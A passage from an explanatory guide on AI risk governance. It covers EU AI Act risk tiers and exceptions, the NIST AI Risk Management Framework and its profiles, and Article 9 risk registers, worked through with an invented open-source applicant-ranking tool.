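None of the four exceptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. Predicting how well people will do a job is profiling, while sorting them by age or height may not be. Because so many Annex III uses consist of judging individuals, the exceptions apply mostly to tools that handle files.

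Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile with this rule. One is a tool for a human supervisor who suspects a student of cheating in an online test. The tool compares the student's typing and mouse movements with known cases of cheating and reports whether they match. The Commission would exempt it as an improvement to finished human work. But the tool uses personal data to evaluate a student's behaviour, which looks like profiling, and a supervisor who only suspects cheating has not finished deciding. A provider would be unwise to rely on this example unless it remains in the final guidelines.

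A provider who uses an exception must still do two things before release. The first is to document the assessment: the system's intended purpose, the Annex III use it falls under, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. National authorities can ask to see this document.

The second duty is to register the system in the EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed dropping this duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it and only shortened the form. On the most natural reading, both duties start with the other Annex III rules in December 2027. Authorities can reassess a system and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the requirements.

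A provider is therefore better off outside Annex III than inside it with an exception. A university chatbot that gives general information about admissions is outside Annex III, so its provider has nothing to register. The provider of a program that sorts the university's application files has to register because Annex III covers that program, even if it never communicates with applicants.

### Transparency duties and everything else

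Article 50 contains four main duties, two for providers and two for deployers:

- The provider of a system that interacts directly with people must make sure they know it is AI, unless that is obvious.
- The provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that machines can read, with an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing.
- The deployer of a system for emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it.
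- The deployer must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission published the final code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) predicts that it will become an important reference point for showing compliance.

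The code gives less legal certainty than a harmonised standard, because following it does not create a presumption that a provider complies. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission assesses whether the code is adequate and can set common rules if it is not. The code is still a sensible place for a small project to start. Open image generators may have the same problem with marking as with filters, since a user with the source code can remove the part that adds the mark.

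If none of these rules apply to a system, it is in the minimal-risk tier. Its provider can follow voluntary codes of conduct. Other laws, such as those on data protection and copyright, still apply.

### Four systems classified

| System | Tier | Reason | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranker | High risk | It evaluates job candidates (Annex III, point 4(a)) and profiles them | Only converting CVs to a standard format: an exception would probably apply |
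| Online shop's chatbot | Transparency risk | It talks to customers and generates text (Article 50(1) and (2)) | Inferring emotions from customers' voices: high risk |
| Exam-marking aid | High risk | It proposes marks that count towards a final grade (Annex III, point 3(b)) | Checking only the wording of the exam questions: an exception would probably apply |
| Spam filter | Minimal risk | It has no listed use, holds no conversations and generates no content | Being designed to screen job applications: high risk |

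The applicant ranker is the easiest of the four to classify. The Commission describes an almost identical tool, which scores candidates and produces lists such as a "top 5", and treats it as high-risk even though recruiters can override the result.

Search tools for recruiters are more debatable. The Act's recitals count searching as a preparatory task. But the Commission treats a tool that searches job boards for people who meet a recruiter's criteria as high-risk, because it produces a shortlist. That view is easy to defend if the tool infers who would suit the job, but harder if it only returns every CV containing the words "Python" and "Ghent". A search that simple may not be an AI system, however.

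A chatbot's risk tier depends largely on what it is used for. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries is subject only to transparency duties. A health insurer's chatbot that asked people about their illnesses and used the answers to set their premiums would be high-risk. The tier also depends on the kind of data the chatbot analyses. The Commission does not regard typed words as biometric data, but the way someone types or speaks can qualify. The Act therefore treats a chatbot that detects anger from a customer's wording differently from one that detects it from the customer's voice.

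The exam-marking aid is high-risk even if a teacher approves every mark. People can reasonably disagree about whether a tutoring program that adjusts exercises to a student's progress is high-risk too. The Commission puts summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, in the high-risk tier, but not formative evaluation, which helps a student learn. However, Annex III also mentions learning outcomes that are used "to steer the learning process", which sounds like adaptive tutoring. The Commission's reading keeps many harmless study aids out of the high-risk tier, but a court might not follow it.

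Few people would dispute that spam filters belong in the minimal-risk tier, but they can cause the same harm as a system in a higher tier. If a firm's filter wrongly sends a job application to the junk folder, the applicant loses the job just as they would if a ranking tool had put them last. The filter stays in the minimal-risk tier because systems are classified by purpose, and the filter's purpose is not recruitment.

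### How many real systems are high-risk

The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by the German organisation appliedAI, applied the Act's draft rules to 106 AI systems used in business. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left 40% unclear, so the true high-risk share in that sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its classification did not account for the exceptions in Article 6(3).

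*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, applies the final Act to 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products. A language model classified each use from public descriptions, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers then gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use. Of the 559 startups they could classify, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk, and none had a banned product.

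The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German AI startups, but this is uncertain because the Commission estimated a share of applications and the institute counted companies. The startups had about four uses each, and a company counted as high-risk if any one of its uses was. If uses were high-risk independently of one another, a rate of 7% per use would make about a quarter of the companies high-risk. Uses within one company are probably related, so the real rate per use is likely higher than 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range.

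The results for generative AI are a better guide to how new projects will be classified. Of the 111 startups in that group, 59% had transparency duties and 12% were high-risk. A small team building on a language model today will probably have duties under Article 50, even if its system falls outside Annex III.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their risk-classification decision tree, as a web tool, with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 employees classify real projects and logged how the other 67 used the tool alone. Participants struggled with legal definitions and the scope of the Act, and clear explanations and examples helped. A volunteer project without a legal department can expect at least as much trouble.

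### Do fixed lists catch the right systems?

Some critics think the lists cover too much. Raposo, for example, complains that the demands on high-risk systems are overregulation. A system that a firm uses once a year to rank ten applicants is in the same tier as one that screens a million people for a multinational, although the second can do far more damage.

Others think the lists cover too few systems or classify them poorly. Schnitzer and colleagues cite Barkane, who argues for stricter rules on emotion recognition, and Hupont, who found that some biometric systems do not fit clearly into one category. The Commission's examples also include a surprising gap. The education list does not cover a system that watches school corridors for bullying, because the system does not monitor tests, though it may be high-risk if it identifies pupils by their faces.

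The Commission's main reply is that a closed list keeps the burden off most systems, even in sensitive areas. The Act also has ways to correct the list, by exempting some minor tools and letting the Commission add or remove uses without a new law.

Both corrections are limited. Many of the systems that critics consider harmless don't qualify for the exceptions because they profile people, and the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. A new ban requires legislation, as the ban on intimate images did.

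The alternative is to judge each system by the harm it is likely to cause, which is closer to the NIST approach. That could separate the two rankers by how many people they affect. But it would leave the first judgement to providers, who have a reason to rate their own risks as low. It would also take a small project more work than looking up a list, since the two maintainers can find recruitment in Annex III within minutes.

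For clear cases like theirs, the list seems the better tool. It works less well in borderline cases, where a provider may need legal advice to learn which tier applies. Better examples in the final guidelines would help with these cases, but they could not add a harmful use that the list omits.

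## Working through the NIST framework's four functions

A team that follows the NIST framework has to work out for itself how its system could hurt people, because the framework has no list of high-risk uses. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) sorts this work into four functions. Govern covers the organisation's rules and responsibilities, and Map covers the system's purpose and the people it could affect. Measure is mostly testing, and Manage means deciding what to do about the results.

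The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a finished piece of work, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" (Map 1.5), and the team decides how to do the work. The table paraphrases three subcategories from each function. NIST doesn't prescribe a format for the results, so the last column shows only one way a small project could record them.

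| Function | Three of its subcategories | A finished output |
|---|---|---|
| Govern (19 subcategories) | 1.1: know and document the legal requirements<br>1.7: plan how to retire a system safely<br>2.1: make roles clear | A page in the repository that names who approves releases, which laws apply and when the team reviews its rules |
| Map (18) | 1.1: describe the purpose, users and setting<br>2.2: document what the system cannot know and how people will oversee it<br>5.1: estimate the likelihood and size of each impact | A description of the intended use and a list of possible harms |
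| Measure (22) | 1.1: choose metrics, starting with the biggest risks<br>2.3: test in conditions similar to real use<br>2.11: evaluate fairness and bias | A test report that also lists what the team did not test |
| Manage (13) | 1.1: decide whether to go ahead<br>1.3: plan a response to each major risk<br>1.4: document the risks that remain | A list of risks with a response to each, and a dated decision on release |

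Users can select the subcategories that suit their resources, because NIST does not intend them as a checklist. A small project has to choose, since two volunteers who tried to complete all 72 might never release anything. Once users have a governance structure, they can take the functions in any order. NIST expects most to go from Govern to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and to return to earlier steps as they learn more.

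### What the work involves

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while a team can apply the other three functions to one system at a time. Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk. A volunteer project has no executives, but it can name the person with the power to stop a release. Govern 6.1 covers risks from other people's software and data. The maintainers of the applicant ranker could meet it with a short list of the libraries and datasets they rely on, including the licence and known problems of each.

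NIST wants the likelihoods in Map 5.1 to come from evidence, such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports or comments from people outside the team. For the ranker, one entry might read: "Qualified applicants who took time off to raise children rank too low. This is likely, because past recruiters marked them down, and serious, because the applicants lose a chance at a job and never learn why."

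After Map, the team should know enough to make a first decision about whether to build the system. For example, a firm that gets ten applications per vacancy can have staff read them instead of building a screening tool. The team returns to this question under Manage 2.1, which calls for considering workable alternatives that do not use AI.

Under Measure 1.1, a team documents the risks it will not or cannot measure, a practice small projects should find useful. Volunteers rarely have the money to test everything, and an employer is much better off knowing that nobody tested the ranker on applicants with disabilities than assuming that somebody did. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. A project with two maintainers who both write code would need to find an outsider, perhaps a recruiter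 willing to spend an afternoon on it.

In Manage 1.3, NIST lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The maintainers could mitigate bias by retraining the ranker, or avoid some of it by dropping support for certain kinds of jobs. Transferring the risk is more questionable, because a contract that makes the employer pay any discrimination claims would protect the maintainers financially but wouldn't help the rejected applicant.

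Some subcategories depend on more control than an open-source project has. Manage 2.4 calls for a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, but the maintainers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. They can withdraw the faulty version and publish a warning, and they should decide in advance who would do that. The same lack of control limits how far they can follow NIST's subcategories on monitoring.

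### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

Most of the Measure function consists of evaluating a system against seven characteristics:

- **Valid and reliable:** it does what it is for and keeps doing it. The ranker should put suitable applicants near the top, including for jobs unlike those in its training data.
- **Safe:** it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them. An applicant should not be able to reach first place by hiding keywords in white text.
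- **Accountable and transparent:** people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the outcome.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can learn how the system works and what its output means. A recruiter should know whether a score of 80 is a prediction of job performance or a measure of similarity to past hires.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** it protects people's control over information about themselves.
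- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** it does not create or worsen unjust differences between people.

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system that ranks applicants at random may treat men and women alike, but nobody should use it, because its rankings don't reflect the applicants' qualifications. Accountability and transparency relate to all the others, because it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair.

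NIST also divides bias into three kinds, and all three could affect the ranker's use. Systemic bias would enter through the training data if the past hiring decisions in it favoured men. Computational and statistical bias would arise if few women had applied for some jobs, leaving the model with little data about them. Human-cognitive bias would appear if recruiters took the ranked list as more objective than their own judgement. Retraining could help with the first two, but the third depends on how the web page presents the list and how the firm trains its recruiters.

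The characteristics can conflict, as NIST notes with the example of predictive accuracy and interpretability. A ranker that adds up points for ten visible factors is easy to explain, while a large neural network may predict better but give recruiters little idea why one applicant ranked above another. Privacy can also conflict with fairness. To test whether the ranker disadvantages an ethnic minority, the maintainers would need to know or guess the ethnicity of the people in their test data, and applicants may have good reasons not to share it. Techniques that protect privacy can also make a system less accurate when data are sparse, as they usually are for small groups.

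NIST acknowledges that measuring the size of a trade-off does not determine which side to favour. It wants organisations to make that choice openly and be able to justify it. It also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which limits how much of one characteristic a team can give up for another. Excellent security does not make up for an unfair ranker, for example, although NIST does not specify how much unfairness is too much.

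### From context to a release decision

Suppose the two maintainers are deciding whether to publish a new version of the ranker. They choose seven subcategories. The figures are invented.

| Subcategory | What the maintainers record |
|---|---|
| Map 1.1 (context) | Small firms use the tool to shortlist applicants for office jobs. Applicants never see the ranking. |
| Map 5.1 (impacts) | Qualified women may rank too low because the training data come from past hiring decisions. Likely and serious. |
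| Map 1.5 (tolerance) | Qualified women must reach the shortlist at no less than 90% of the rate for qualified men, and the reverse. |
| Measure 2.11 (fairness) | On 2,000 invented CVs per group, 60% of qualified women and 75% of qualified men reach the shortlist. The women's rate is 80% of the men's, so the version fails. |
| Manage 1.3 (response) | Mitigate: stop using career gaps as a factor. On new CVs, the rates are 70% and 74%, a ratio of about 95%. |
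| Manage 1.4 (remaining risk) | A small gap remains. Nobody has tested the effects of age, ethnicity or disability. |
| Manage 1.1 (decision) | Publish, with the remaining risks at the top of the instructions. |

The maintainers must choose the limit in the third row themselves because the framework does not provide one. If they had chosen 80%, the first version would have passed and could have been published unchanged. They should therefore set the limit before they see the results. Otherwise, they may see a ratio of 80% and be tempted to decide that it is good enough.

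The limit also needs to allow for chance. With 2,000 CVs per group, the second result is fairly reliable. With 200 per group and the same percentages, the true ratio could easily be as low as 84%, so the maintainers could not be confident they had met their own limit. This is why NIST expects test results to come with a measure of uncertainty.

The risk tolerance set under Map 1.5 also determines how much risk management a system needs under Govern 1.3. Under Measure 2.6, the team has to show that the remaining safety risk does not exceed that tolerance, which it can't do if it left Map 1.5 blank.

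The decision in the last row is debatable, and a more cautious team would wait until it had tested for age, ethnicity and disability. Both teams would have followed the framework, but that wouldn't show that the ranker was lawful. Discrimination law and the AI Act have their own requirements, which the maintainers should have identified under Govern 1.1.

### Could a careless organisation complete the process?

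A careless company could follow the same seven steps with a limit of 50%. It could find that its ranker shortlists qualified women at 60% of the rate for men, record that the system is within tolerance, and release it. Its paperwork would look as complete as the maintainers'. The main criticism of the framework is that a process without thresholds can make a bad decision look well managed. The problem matters more if others reward the paperwork, as some US state laws do for companies that follow the framework.

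The US policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that companies building the most capable AI models decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would have NIST and other agencies, including the Department of Energy's national laboratories, set common hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be modeled on the government's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so they would not settle what counts as acceptable bias in a hiring tool.

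NIST leaves risk tolerance to the framework's users because acceptable risk depends heavily on the application and setting, and changes with technology and social norms. An error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender would be unacceptable in a tool that reads X-rays, so a single limit for both would be useless. Setting a separate limit for every use would require a very long document that would soon be out of date.

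There may also have been a practical reason. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed to the framework over 18 months, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, a page in NIST's online resource centre. They would probably not have agreed on how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject.

NIST does set some limits on the user's freedom. Organisations should follow existing risk criteria in their sector or profession, and define a "reasonable" tolerance only where there are none. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, has published a framework with illustrative risk tiers that its examiners can use to evaluate banks' AI. A bank setting its tolerance should take this framework into account, but our two maintainers have no comparable document to draw on.

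NIST also says that if a system presents unacceptable risks, the organisation should safely stop developing and deploying it until the risks can be managed. Its examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk. This would cover the worst cases, but it might not cover a biased ranking system that denies a few hundred people a job interview.

NIST's reasoning is persuasive for a document that has to cover every use of AI, but much weaker for a single use. Two companies that sell hiring tools to the same employers have no obvious reason to accept different levels of bias, and applicants did not agree to either level. The AI Act does not set a numerical limit on bias either, but once its high-risk rules apply, an authority will be able to reject a provider's judgement, which no outsider can do under the NIST framework alone.

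A written risk tolerance still has some value. An employee who objects to a limit of 50% can cite it, and so can a customer or a court if they see the document. Without it, the company could claim afterwards that it never knew about the risk. But this helps only if someone reads the document and cares what it says. NIST says that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability, culture or incentives that effective risk management needs.

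NIST also acknowledges that some questions about risk tolerance are unresolved, and that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts. It keeps a roadmap of work to fill gaps in knowledge, practice and guidance, but how much of that work NIST does itself depends partly on its resources.

### The Playbook and profiles

The Playbook, one of two kinds of help NIST offers with applying the framework, is an online companion that suggests actions for achieving the outcomes in the subcategories. Like the framework, it is voluntary, and users can combine the suggestions that fit into their own guidance. Users working on a small project could look up only the subcategories they have chosen. The Playbook does not solve the problem of thresholds, since users still decide which suggestions to follow.

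A profile is a version of the framework adapted to a particular setting. NIST describes use-case profiles for specific uses, such as hiring, and cross-sectoral profiles for technologies or activities common to many industries, such as large language models. Because a use-case profile reflects its user's risk tolerance, it is a good place to set the thresholds that the framework lacks. A group of employers and developers could write a hiring profile with a common limit on bias, and a customer could then require it by contract. The limit would bind only those who accepted it, but a company would find it harder to loosen than a limit it had chosen alone.

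Organisations can also use profiles to plan improvements. A current profile describes how an organisation manages AI risk now, and a target profile describes the outcomes it wants. The differences between them become a list of things to do. NIST does not prescribe a template, so the maintainers could use a table with three rows:

| Subcategory | Current profile | Target profile |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.1 (roles) | Either maintainer can publish a release alone | Both maintainers must approve a release |
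| Measure 2.11 (fairness) | Tests compare women and men | Tests also cover age and disability |
| Manage 4.3 (errors and incidents) | Users email the maintainers about errors | A public page lists known errors and fixes |

The first gap costs nothing to close, so the maintainers might start there, even though the second matters more to applicants. The target profile should be one the project can reach, because two volunteers who copied a bank's profile would mostly be listing things they were never going to do.

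### The Generative AI Profile and its twelve risks

NIST published its best-known profile, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the profile's twelve risks, which the table explains in plain terms.

| Risk | What it means |
|---|---|
| CBRN information | Help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
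| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Material such as threats or encouragement of self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaking personal data or working it out from other data |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources that models consume |
| Harmful bias | Worse treatment or results for some groups |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much, or otherwise misjudging it |
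| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of misleading content |
| Information security | Help for hackers, or attacks on the system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying protected works |
| Obscene or degrading content | Material such as sexual images of children or of people who did not consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Hidden problems in models, data or software from others |

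Some entries in the list are harms to people, while others, such as the last one, are ways for harms to arise. A single failure can therefore belong in several rows, so a team should not add up the rows as if they were separate.

The applicant ranker does not generate content, so the maintainers could leave this profile aside. The profile would apply if they added a language model to summarize each CV in three lines. The model might invent a degree the applicant never earned (confabulation), and a recruiter might then read only the summary (a problem of human-AI configuration). If the model came from another company, the maintainers might not know what data it was trained on. The feature would be unlikely to provide weapons information, so they could dismiss that risk in one sentence.

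The profile also suggests actions for dealing with these risks and links them to the framework. *NIST: Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, by an organisation that contributed comments, puts the number of actions at more than 200, far too many for a small team. A sensible approach is to rule out the risks that clearly do not apply and look up actions only for the two or three most serious that remain. The profile is also more than two years old, a long time in generative AI, so the twelve risks are better treated as a starting point than as a complete list.

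### What the 2025 order would remove

The deletions that the White House ordered in July 2025 affect less of the framework than one might expect, because none of the 72 subcategories mentions two of the targets, misinformation and climate change, by name. The closest is Measure 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and managing models.

The framework refers to diversity in its Govern and Map functions. The category Govern 3 gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Govern 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, and Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Deleting these passages would not necessarily affect fairness testing, which has its own subcategory.

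The deletions could still make some harms easier to miss. Two maintainers with similar lives might not think to ask how their ranker treats people who took years off to care for a parent. But they can get much of the same benefit from Govern 5.1, which calls for teams to collect and consider feedback from outsiders.

The order could affect the Generative AI Profile more than the framework, because a quarter of the risks the profile lists (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) are close to subjects in the order. However, the order as NIST describes it mentions only the framework, so it is unclear what should happen to the profile.

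### A profile for critical infrastructure

While revising the framework, NIST has also started a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan on 7 April. The profile is meant to point operators to specific risk management practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. Its topics include deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output, and fail-safe operation, where a system fails without causing danger.

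Many current AI systems would have difficulty meeting requirements like these. A language model that answers the same question differently each time is a poor fit for a plant that needs predictable controls. One of the note's examples is an autonomous vehicle or robot with a deterministic fail-safe controller, so the machine's safety does not depend on the AI alone.

The profile may eventually affect small projects through their customers. For example, a water company that uses an open-source tool to detect pump faults might start asking the maintainers for test results or a list of the tool's AI components. Sheh and Stanley promise practical steps for people at any level of AI expertise, and they ask for examples of gaps in existing guidance. Maintainers who expect requests from customers could join the feedback group that NIST (2026) set up, which is open to suppliers of every kind.

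### The draft of version 2.0

As of June 2026, NIST had not published an "AI RMF 2.0", although several websites had reported that spring that it had. The agency's main web page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described version 1.0 as under revision in June and listed no successor.

NIST released a draft successor to version 1.0 of the framework in December. On a page dated 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) calls the draft the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 and invites public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term used in President Trump's September order. NIST had already adopted the term on its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which was last modified on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. The new name does not mean the framework is now about machines smarter than people.

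The announcement's graphic still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so the four functions seem likely to remain. The version number suggests that other changes are substantial, because under the numbering system in version 1.0, NIST changes the first digit only for major revisions. Deleting a few references seems unlikely to qualify as one.

A project that needs a framework today can use version 1.0, since the new text is a draft and NIST may change it after the comments. The main practical risk is that the subcategory numbers will change. If the maintainers label a record "fairness test for women and men (Measure 2.11 in version 1.0)", they can still find and use it under version 2.0.

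## Running the risk management process for a high-risk system

Under the NIST framework, the two maintainers can decide for themselves how much bias to tolerate. The provider of a high-risk system has less freedom under Article 9 of the AI Act. Suppose it is December 2027, the maintainers have sold their first support contract to the firm of 40 people, and no exemption for older systems applies. They are almost certainly the provider of the applicant ranker, so Article 9 binds them.

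The European Commission's *Article 9* (consolidated text, July 2026) requires the provider to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system, which it describes as a continuous process that runs through the AI system's whole life. The Act does not define those four verbs, but *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) suggests a reading based on the 2021 proposal. A provider establishes the risk management system when the responsible people approve written procedures, and implements it when staff understand and follow them. The provider documents the system in a form it can show to an authority, and maintains it through regular review. For a two-person provider, a few pages and a recurring review date might be enough.

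Schuett describes Article 9 as a backup. The Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, will not remove every risk, so the provider has to look for the remaining risks and deal with them.

### From finding risks to choosing measures

**Identify.** The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it as intended. Article 9 prescribes no method, but Schuett mentions lists of typical risks, databases of past incidents and scenario analysis. Searching an incident database is worthwhile because a provider can hardly call a risk unforeseeable if it has already occurred with a similar product. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. For the ranker, these could include 17-year-olds applying for apprenticeships and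 applicants with disabilities.

The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks, this time including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the definition of such misuse covers predictable human behaviour and interaction with other AI systems. Examples would be applicants using a chatbot to rewrite their CVs to resemble those of past hires, or a manager running the ranker on current staff to decide whom to dismiss.

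Article 9 is unclear about whether providers must take measures against foreseeable misuse, but the safer reading is that they must. The article requires measures against the risks identified in the first step, which mentions only intended use. Read alone, that requirement would let a provider estimate the risks of misuse and then ignore them. But paragraph 5 calls for reducing the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2, which include the risks of misuse.

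After release, the provider evaluates further risks that appear in its monitoring data. The maintainers can start earlier, because people have used the free version for years and some will have complained.

**Risk measures follow a set order.** The provider first removes or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. It also gives deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training. Design comes first because a warning works only if someone reads it. If the ranker marks people down for career gaps, the maintainers should remove that factor before considering a warning in the manual.

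Measures can also interfere with one another, and paragraph 4 requires the provider to take this into account. For example, hiding the ranker's scores might lead recruiters to rely on them less, but it would make the ranking harder to interpret.

Article 9 concerns only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. If hiring tools could put recruiters out of work, the maintainers do not have to record that risk in their file. A harder case is an applicant whom the same ranker rejects at 50 employers. No single employer causes that, but the maintainers should probably include it because they could reduce it by design, for example by varying the order of applicants with nearly equal scores.

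### A risk register for the applicant ranker

A risk register is a table of risks with a response to each. Article 9 does not require this format, but it is a convenient way to document the process. The figures here are invented, and the first row continues the fairness test from the NIST example.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Measure | Residual risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified women rank too low because the training data come from past hiring decisions | High: in tests, 60% of qualified women reached the shortlist, against 75% of qualified men | Serious: lost interviews, possibly unlawful discrimination | Design: remove career gaps as a factor and retrain | Medium: 70% against 74% | First maintainer |
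| Recruiters reject everyone outside the top ten without reading their CVs | High: the firm has one recruiter and many applicants | Serious: nobody catches the ranker's mistakes | Design: show each CV before its rank. Control: add five lower-ranked CVs to every review. Training: one session for recruiters | Medium: a hurried recruiter can still skim | Second maintainer |
| The tool cannot read an unusual layout and drops the applicant | Low: 3 of 1,000 test CVs | Serious: the applicant never learns why | Control: list unreadable files separately for a person to open | Low | First maintainer |

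The "low" rating in the third row still means about one person a year at a firm that receives 300 applications. Including the number makes the entry more useful because readers can do this calculation and disagree with the rating.

The owner is the person who has to act when something changes. The maintainers can own the design of the review page, but they cannot make the firm's recruiter attend a training session. They should state in the instructions that the measure depends on the firm, and lower their estimate of its effect if the firm does nothing.

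### How multiplied scores mislead

Many risk registers replace verbal ratings with scores from 1 to 5 and multiply likelihood by severity. The resulting scores can rank risks in the wrong order, even though they look precise.

Suppose thousands of employers now run the ranker, and the maintainers are worried about two kinds of faulty update. The first would wrongly reject 10,000 applicants with foreign degrees, and the chance of it is 1 in 1,000 per update. The second would garble one CV layout and wrongly reject 100 people, with a chance of 1 in 100. On scales where each step means ten times more, the scores could look like this:

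| Faulty update | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product | Expected wrongful rejections per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign degrees | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Garbled layout | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The garbled layout ranks first by score, although the other fault would do ten times as much harm on average. The scores are ordinal, so they only give an order. A severity of 5 is worse than a 3, but that doesn't make it five-thirds as bad. If the maintainers relabelled the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order would stay the same, but the products would become 16 for the other fault and 8 for the garbled layout, which would reverse the ranking.

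A team can avoid this problem by using estimates in real units, if it has them. Otherwise, it can keep likelihood and severity in separate columns and look at the most severe risks first, however unlikely they seem.

### Human oversight and automation bias

The second row of the register relies on a person to catch the ranker's mistakes. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and can leave others to the deployer.

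The main weakness of human oversight is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of this bias, but awareness is probably not enough.

Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested the problem in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a CV-screening experiment with 528 participants. Participants chose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one race. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and signalled race through names and memberships. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases.

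The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in one respect. The candidates were similarly qualified, so participants lost little by following the AI, and a recruiter might resist a plainly bad recommendation. But much of the harm from a biased ranker occurs in close cases like these, where someone reviewing one shortlist at a time would see no obvious error.

Providers should therefore not assume that a human reviewer reduces a risk by much. The maintainers could measure the reduction by planting ten wrong rankings in a practice session. If recruiters catch three, oversight removes roughly 30% of such errors, and the register should use that figure. The test probably overestimates the reduction, since people pay more attention in a practice session than during a busy workday.

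### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

Under Article 9(5), the provider's measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall judgement matters because several risks can affect the same person. A woman with an unusual CV who returns to work after five years away could be affected by the risks in all three rows of the register.

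The Act does not say who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or by what criteria. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may later disagree. If the risk is too high, the provider has to reduce it further or abandon the release.

In the ranker's first row, women reach the shortlist at about 95% of the men's rate, well above the 90% minimum that the maintainers set under the NIST framework. But with 2,000 CVs per group, the gap of four percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Article 9 of the EU AI Act calls for reducing risks by design as far as technically feasible, so if removing one more factor would close the gap, meeting the maintainers' own minimum may not be enough to comply.

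During negotiations over the Act, the Commission wanted this standard to require providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, while Parliament wanted it to include what is "reasonably" acceptable, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called the Commission's approach unworkable. It favoured reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations, along with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of affected people.

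The final text does not clearly adopt either position. "As far as technically feasible" is close to the Commission's wording and does not mention cost, but Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, and it calls for an "appropriate balance" between measures. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable residual risk to proportionality, precaution and the safety principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a provider can stop once a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. That principle gives an otherwise endless process a sensible stopping point, but a court could read "technically feasible" more strictly.

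### Can a harm to someone's rights be an acceptable risk?

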